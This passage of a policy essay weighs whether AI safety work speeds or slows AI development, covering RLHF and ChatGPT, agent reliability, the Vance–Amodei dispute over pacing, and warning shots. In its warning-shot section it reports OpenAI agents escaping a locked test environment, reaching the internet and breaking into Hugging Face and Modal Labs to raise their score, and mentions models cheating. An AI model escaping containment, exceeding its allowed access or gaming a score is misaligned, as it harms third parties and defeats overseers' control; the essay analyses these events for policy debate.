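Two OpenAI models allow a closer comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. Another participant in the discussion found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue than text-davinci-002. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI may also have changed the training data. Both models learned from human ratings, so the difference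 between them shows the effect of reinforcement learning, not of human feedback as a whole.

A few weeks later, Microsoft released a chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that became notorious for its aggressive replies. Habryka considered it "economically unviable" and took it as evidence of what happens without RLHF. But he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it, and others thought Microsoft had just trained it badly.

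Sydney illustrates why a company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares about its worst replies as well as its typical ones, which average scores don't measure separately. One participant suggested that RLHF might improve good answers only a little but do much more to prevent bad ones. If so, Christiano could be right about the average comparison and Habryka about the commercial value.

Habryka and Christiano also tried to estimate how much sooner ChatGPT would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Habryka thought ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, out of a total that he guessed was $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2% to 5%. He guessed that it would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only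 one year. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected more of the money to go directly into AGI and thought ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft.

The estimates differ by a factor of eight, and both are guesses. But even if RLHF accounted for all of the higher estimate, 16 weeks (about 0.3 years), it would offset only a little over half of the half-year lost in the worked example. The effect on adoption could be larger than the effect on capability progress, since ChatGPT introduced many millions of people to AI. Christiano expected the public to discover how good the models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so on his view ChatGPT brought the discovery forward by less than four months.

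Another participant objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had no lasting effect, and if they would not have, it did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits.

His reply is convincing, because the main effect of most research is to make something happen sooner. It also means that we have to count the time gained for both safety and capabilities. Christiano argued that his team developed RLHF before it mattered much commercially, so safety researchers could start on the next problem early, and that companies would have adopted the method once they needed it. This is a good defence if the head start was long and productive. But Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up methods did not work well on GPT-3 and seemed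 to start working only with later models, which makes the head start less valuable.

### Whether unreliability limits use

The RLHF argument concerned a chatbot, and a person can ignore a chatbot's wrong answers. Errors matter more when an agent takes many actions in a row. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and one mistake ruins the task, it completes 82% of ten-step tasks but only 13% of hundred-step tasks. To complete 82% of the longer tasks, it must get 99.8% of its steps right. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the agent useful for tasks ten times as long.

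Companies do keep tight control over their agents. Pan and colleagues conducted 20 interviews and surveyed the builders of 86 agents that were already in use or being piloted.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Agents that take at most ten steps before a person steps in | 68% |
| Agents whose results people check | 74% |
| Builders who rank technical performance, including reliability, as their top challenge | 38% |
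| Builders who rank compliance first | 17% |
| Builders who rank governance first | 3% |

In the interviews, teams said they gave up some capability to keep control. Some let an agent read data but not change anything. Others gave an agent to their own employees first, because mistakes would do less harm internally and someone could correct them quickly.

These results suggest that unreliability limits what companies let agents do more than whether they use agents at all. The survey covered only projects that had reached users or a pilot, so it can't show how many companies gave up because their agents made too many mistakes. Reliability was not the only reason for the limits on steps, since long tasks can also be slow. Agents have improved a great deal since the study ended in November 2025, so a typical limit of ten steps may already be out of date.

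More recent evidence also supports this argument. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) studied 12 companies and found that the effort of checking an agent's work was still an obstacle. One company avoided using AI to write the software built into its products because the code was too difficult to review and debug. If checking the work takes as long as doing it, even a fast, capable agent saves little time.

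Models might become more reliable as they improve, without any separate effort, in which case safety work would deserve little of the credit. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that large gains in capability over 24 months had brought only small gains in reliability. They measured reliability separately from the share of tasks an agent completes. For example, two agents might each succeed on 90% of attempts, but one always fails at the same tenth of the tasks, while the other has a 10% chance of failing at any task. The first is easier to use, because staff can learn which tasks to do themselves.

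Rabanser and colleagues measure this kind of consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. The predictable agent scores 1 and the unpredictable one 0.64.

Work on reliability could speed up adoption, because gains in capability do not automatically make AI more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, who mentioned unreliability more often than any other concern. But people can have that concern and still use AI every day, as the growth in users suggests.

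It is also doubtful how much of this work would prevent a disaster. Rabanser and colleagues did not study deliberate attacks or whether a model's goals match people's values. They left safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1% could still score well on average.

Greater reliability could make a disaster more likely if it leads companies to supervise agents less. Suppose a company halves the chance that any one action causes serious damage, then lets its agents take four times as many actions without supervision. The expected number of serious failures doubles. p1 has gone up, even though the product is better and customers may be right to prefer it.

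Companies will pay for some kinds of safety work much more readily than others. A customer notices within days if an agent keeps getting invoices wrong, and will pay for one that doesn't. The same customer can't tell whether an agent has a one in a million chance of shutting down a power grid, so a company that removes that danger may not be able to charge more for its product.

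## The argument that AI safety work slows progress

Safety work slows AI down if it takes more time than it saves by preventing disasters. People who expect a slowdown disagree about whether that is bad. US Vice President J. D. Vance objects to a slower pace because people wait longer for AI's benefits and foreign rivals may catch up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a slower pace so that researchers have time to make AI safe.

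### The cost of delay

Vance told an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He wanted countries to build power plants and chip factories instead. He also warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Adamson & Madhani, 2025). But he said this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window" (Hodges, 2025).

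His argument depends on AI being very beneficial, so that people lose something with every year of waiting. The Free Press quotes his prediction that AI will make people "more productive, more prosperous, and more free". Amodei agrees about the benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

The victims of a delay are easy to overlook because nobody can name them. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of people who resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 10 billion miles of human driving a year would result in about 109 deaths. If self-driving cars halved that number, each year of delay would mean about 55 more deaths, but these would get far less attention than a crash that kills one pedestrian.

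But a year's delay in AI research does not always delay the benefits by a year. Kapoor and colleagues point out that AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, while clinical trials still take years. Patients lose little from a late discovery if promising drugs for their disease are already waiting for trials, but they lose the whole year if there are none. The harm from slowing AI therefore depends on whether discovery or trials are holding up treatment, which differs from one disease to another.

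Vance also assumes that safety rules would cause much of the delay. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, takes the same view in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. The institute praised Vance for rejecting regulation based on the precautionary principle, under which makers must show that a product is safe before selling it. It prefers "permissionless innovation", which lets people build and sell things by default and deals with harm when it appears.

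That approach works best when harm appears quickly and someone can repair it. Hospitals used Epic's sepsis model for about three years before researchers showed publicly that it missed two thirds of cases. But requiring every such model to pass a long trial would also have delayed the good ones. R Street's position is more convincing for a tool that summarises documents than for one that could help someone attack a power grid.

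Finally, Vance worries about rivals. He said the United States led in AI and that his administration planned to keep that lead. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, the world may get the same dangerous systems at almost the same time, from developers Americans trust less.

Supporters of a slowdown reply that a lead is useful partly because it gives the leader time to be careful. A country nine months ahead can spend three months on safety and still be first. This reply fails if the lead is only a few weeks, if nobody knows how long it is, or if the extra time doesn't make AI meaningfully safer.

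### Slowing AI on purpose

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories a few days later, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They were concerned that companies under intense competitive pressure were also using AI to automate AI research.

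The letter's signatories wanted the government to help build the means of slowing AI in case it ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. According to SiliconANGLE, they believed that those means did not yet exist. They did not ask for a slowdown itself, although the letter is often described as a call for one. Someone who opposes a slowdown today could sign such a letter to have the option later.

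The signatories were also a minority. On the first evening, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff had signed, according to a count reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Senior researchers were overrepresented. We can't tell how many of the others disagreed and how many had not seen the letter or preferred not to sign in public.

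Amodei went further that September and called for companies to slow down immediately. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build better AI, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and that in July OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test and attacked other companies.

Amodei's case depends on researchers using the extra time well. He thinks a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because AI models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks. Studying their faults would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

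The same objection may apply again. If future dangerous models differ from today's as much as today's differ from those of 2023, work on today's models may be of limited use, and researchers would learn more by building the next ones. But the objection is weaker than it was, because researchers can now work on actual cases of models escaping and cheating, and a method that can't prevent those is unlikely to control a more capable model.

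Slowing down also works much better if rivals do it too. According to Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, asked in September why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down. The companies would answer that each of them loses ground by slowing down alone, the problem described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei adds that some agreements between competitors are legally difficult without government support.

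Sacks was partly right, because Anthropic has since slowed down a little without being told to. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company postponed the main training of its next models by at least six weeks. It also now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help improve future ones, and it is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks is almost half the lead. The delay is a real sacrifice for the company, though it is short compared with the year or two Amodei hopes for.

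*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, therefore proposed a law requiring companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit independent evaluators. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. Amodei still considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits.

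To illustrate how much such a wait would slow progress, suppose a company produces a new generation of models every 180 days. The law would stop only the use of the new model for the 60 to 90 days, so researchers could keep working with the old one. If they worked two thirds as fast as they would with the new model, they would lose 20 to 30 days, and progress would slow by 10% to 14%. If all research stopped during the wait, a generation would take 240 to 270 days, and progress would slow by 25% to 33%. The wait slows AI most when the new model is far better at research than the old one, which is also when Amodei thinks a wait is most needed.

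Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that large laboratories can afford the fixed costs, while the many businesses building small custom models cannot. Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies. An audit costing $10 million a year would take 0.01% of revenue at a company that earns $100 billion, and 20% at one that earns $50 million.

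Lawmakers could avoid most of this by applying the rules only to frontier models, which few companies can afford to build. VandeHei and Allen reply instead that small models can be dangerous too, especially when people can download them and remove their safeguards. The two replies conflict, because exempting small models to meet Sacks's complaint would leave that danger unaddressed.

It is also fair to question the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and asks whether the industry should police itself. A general slowdown tends to preserve the companies' ranking, which benefits whoever is ahead. This is a good reason for someone other than the companies to write and enforce the rules, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

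Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Some employees at the leading companies want their employers to stop training new models entirely.

### Products can stop while research continues

The speeds of adoption and capability progress can differ more in AI than in most technologies, but both sides often speak of "slowing AI" as if the two were the same.

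Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that in November 2026 both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold. Her sources said people inside the companies were debating whether to keep the strongest future models for internal use only. One of Anthropic's mathematicians had already used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Even if a public backlash had driven away every chatbot user, it would not directly have prevented this internal use.

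It would not have prevented July's attack either, because the models responsible had not been released. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Most technologies need customers to improve. An AI model, unlike a nuclear reactor, can help researchers build its successor even if the public never uses it. Losing customers would eventually hurt an AI company, but one with rich investors could carry on for years, and would have a strong incentive to do so if it expected to win the customers back with a better model.

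Measures meant to slow AI can slow adoption or capability progress. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, which delays adoption. Its 14-day wait limits internal use, which affects capability progress. Vance's complaint is mostly about slow adoption, since nobody benefits from a model that stays in a laboratory. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" are mostly worried about capability.

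The historical cases also measured different things.

| Technology | Evidence about use | Evidence about research or technical progress |
|---|---|---|
| Gene therapy | Very little, as almost no products existed | Patents fell at listed firms and rose at public laboratories |
| CT scanners | High-radiation scans fell by about 20% | Safety patents rose sharply |
| Medical implants | No significant fall in operations | Implant patents fell by 36% |
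| Clinical decision support | Hospital adoption and numbers of devices | Little, apart from a better second sepsis model |
| Robotaxis | Rides kept growing | Only indirect, from crash rates |
| Jet airliners | No passenger service for 29 months | Boeing's prototype flew three months after the second Comet crash |
| IUDs | American use fell from 10% to 0.8% of contraceptive users | Little, apart from a new hormonal model |
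| Nuclear power | Orders, construction and operating reactors | None |

Patents are an imperfect measure because they count research activity, not how well a technology works. Still, the longest delays in the table, for IUDs and nuclear power, were in use or construction. Where researchers measured invention, it fell in some places and rose in others, often because an accident redirected it. A fall in IUD use is therefore weak evidence that a visible failure would slow the development of AI's capabilities.

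Kapoor and colleagues object to the focus on capability because they think people and organisations set the pace of change. They observe that some of the industry's strongest critics share its leaders' belief that capability decides everything, and so concentrate on slowing it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that adoption in dangerous uses lags decades behind invention, largely for safety reasons. On this view, a year's pause in capability progress would harm society less than Vance fears and protect it less than Amodei hopes. They think society would do better to reform its institutions and prepare to withstand attacks and accidents.

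The clinical cases support the argument that adoption is slow. Accurate diagnostic programs existed in the 1970s, and hospitals mostly ignored them for decades. But the argument is weaker inside an AI company, where the people who build a model can start using it the same day. OpenAI's agents were also able to attack someone without any hospital or bank adopting them first.

Amodei also thinks institutions are slow, and this alarms him. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Slow institutions delay AI's effects where those effects depend on them, as in medicine. But if an attack can spread over the internet without anyone's approval, slow institutions delay only the defence.

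Researchers also disagree about how much AI can speed up AI research. Kapoor and colleagues tested leading AI agents on open-ended research and report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Amodei reports much faster progress, driven mainly by AI. Both can be right if AI speeds up the well-defined parts of the work, such as writing code and running experiments, while people still choose the questions.

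### Warning shots

A *warning shot* is a harmful but limited AI incident that leads people to take larger risks seriously. If early failures slow a technology, someone who wants AI slowed might conclude that small failures are useful and that preventing them lets AI advance faster. The AI executive who told Stuart Russell that a Chernobyl-scale disaster would be the best case reasoned similarly.

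Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 10%, and a small incident has a one in ten chance of producing rules that would cut the risk to 5%. On average, the incident would lower the risk by half a percentage point. Safety work that prevents the incident loses that reduction. If the same work lowers the risk of a catastrophe by more than half a point in other ways, it is still worth doing, even before we count the people the incident would have hurt.

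The argument is strongest against safety work that removes only visible, minor faults. Customers pay companies to fix these faults. A product without them may still be dangerous, and people would no longer have the faults to warn them.

July's incident is the best test so far. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit faulty software, with some of their safeguards reduced. According to Axios, the models escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, had called the police before it knew who was responsible. The immediate damage was limited, and many people called the incident a warning shot.

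The industry responded strongly to the attack. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it had forced the company to pause its model training, and that companies might have to slow down to give society time to prepare. OpenAI tightened its safeguards in August (Maundrill, 2026, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*). When Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, the four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

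Some of this would have happened anyway. Anthropic asked for a coordinated pause or slowdown on 4 June, almost seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, 2026). "Pacing the Frontier" raises concerns about automated research that its signatories would have had without the attack. Constantin reports that no safety incident caused Anthropic's six-week delay. The clearest effects of the attack are OpenAI's own pause and safeguards, and Amodei's change of mind, which he attributes partly to the attack.

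The government did much less. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump and Congress were not rushing to act in September. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's call. Some officials were annoyed with the people giving the warnings. Curi's *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026) reports that lawmakers and the White House had begun to see AI's leaders as a political liability.

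Those who did respond drew different lessons from the attack. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said it was a warning "to not make them smarter" (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*). Zahra Timsah, who heads an AI governance company, wanted more rigorous testing and containment. The law professor Kate Klonick argued that self-serving hype about rogue AI was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes (Klonick, 2026, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*). The journalist Eoin Higgins wrote that OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents properly and that they had followed a logical path to an outside server (Higgins, 2026, *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*).

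Better security for the test environment would miss the main problem if Soares is right, and a worldwide limit on AI would miss it if Higgins is right. Both could be right, since Uber's crash in Tempe also involved both immature software and weak supervision. But a government that has to choose one law may well choose the one that addresses the less important cause.

Months before the Hugging Face incident, two OpenAI employees warned executives that nobody was properly monitoring the new models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly to release the models on time, according to New York Times reporting quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). This is the best evidence for the warning-shot argument, since an actual attack prompted action that the employees' emails had not. It also shows that the problem could be discovered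 without an attack.

Responses can also provoke a backlash or fade. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, written six months before the attack, Amodei (2026) argues that some of the least sensible voices dominated the alarm about AI in 2023 and 2024, and that they made a backlash inevitable by demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it. OpenAI's pause in training evidently did not last, because new breakthroughs there were shocking researchers by November.

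So a person who wants AI slowed has little reason to let small failures happen, because the failures would certainly do harm and might not lead to a useful response. Anyone known to hold back a fix for this purpose would also lose the trust that a later warning depends on. A better approach is to find dangerous behaviour in well-contained tests and publish it, as Amodei's embedded evaluators are supposed to do. The ignored emails suggest that a report may move people less than an attack does, but a regulator with the power to stop a release doesn't need to be frightened into using it.

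### Harm that nobody recovers from

The historical cases can teach us only so much about AI, because after each accident people were still around to investigate it, file lawsuits and build a better version. People could also rebuild after some of the disasters that worry Amodei. He fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a group of misbehaving agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But if AI killed everyone or permanently took control from humanity, there would be no later adoption to delay.

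The break-even formula for safety work fails when a disaster would cause an endless delay. It multiplies the chance of a disaster by the years of delay, so any reduction in risk, however tiny, would justify any finite wait. We need to compare the value lost instead. Suppose AI's benefits are worth 5% less for each year they come later, and going ahead now carries a 10% risk of disaster. A one-year slowdown could lower that risk.

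If the disaster would only delay the benefits by five years, going ahead preserves about 98% of their value on average. A year's slowdown preserves at most 95%, even if it removes the risk completely, so it isn't worth it on these grounds. If the disaster would end the benefits forever, going ahead preserves only 90%. The slowdown is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk from 10% to below

1 − 0.9/0.95 ≈ 5.3%

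The result depends heavily on how much we value future benefits. When benefits lose only 1% of their value per year, the slowdown is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of an unrecoverable disaster to below 9.1%. It still isn't worthwhile for recoverable disasters. These figures leave out the deaths and injuries a recoverable disaster would cause, which might justify a slowdown by themselves.

Vance and Amodei could therefore agree about every past accident and still disagree about AI. They differ on how likely an irreversible disaster is and whether a slower pace would make it less likely. Past accidents can't show how likely such a disaster is, because nobody would have survived to record a technology that destroyed everyone. They provide only slightly more evidence about whether slowing down would help.

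The warning-shot argument is also weaker when the harm is irreversible, because a warning helps only if it comes before the harm and people act on it in time. Congress did not protect suppliers of implant materials until eight years after Vitek went bankrupt, and Pennsylvania took four months after the Tempe crash to publish guidance that was only voluntary. The United States had passed no new law by the beginning of December 2026, and if Amodei's forecast is right, the far more dangerous agents could arrive between March and September 2027.
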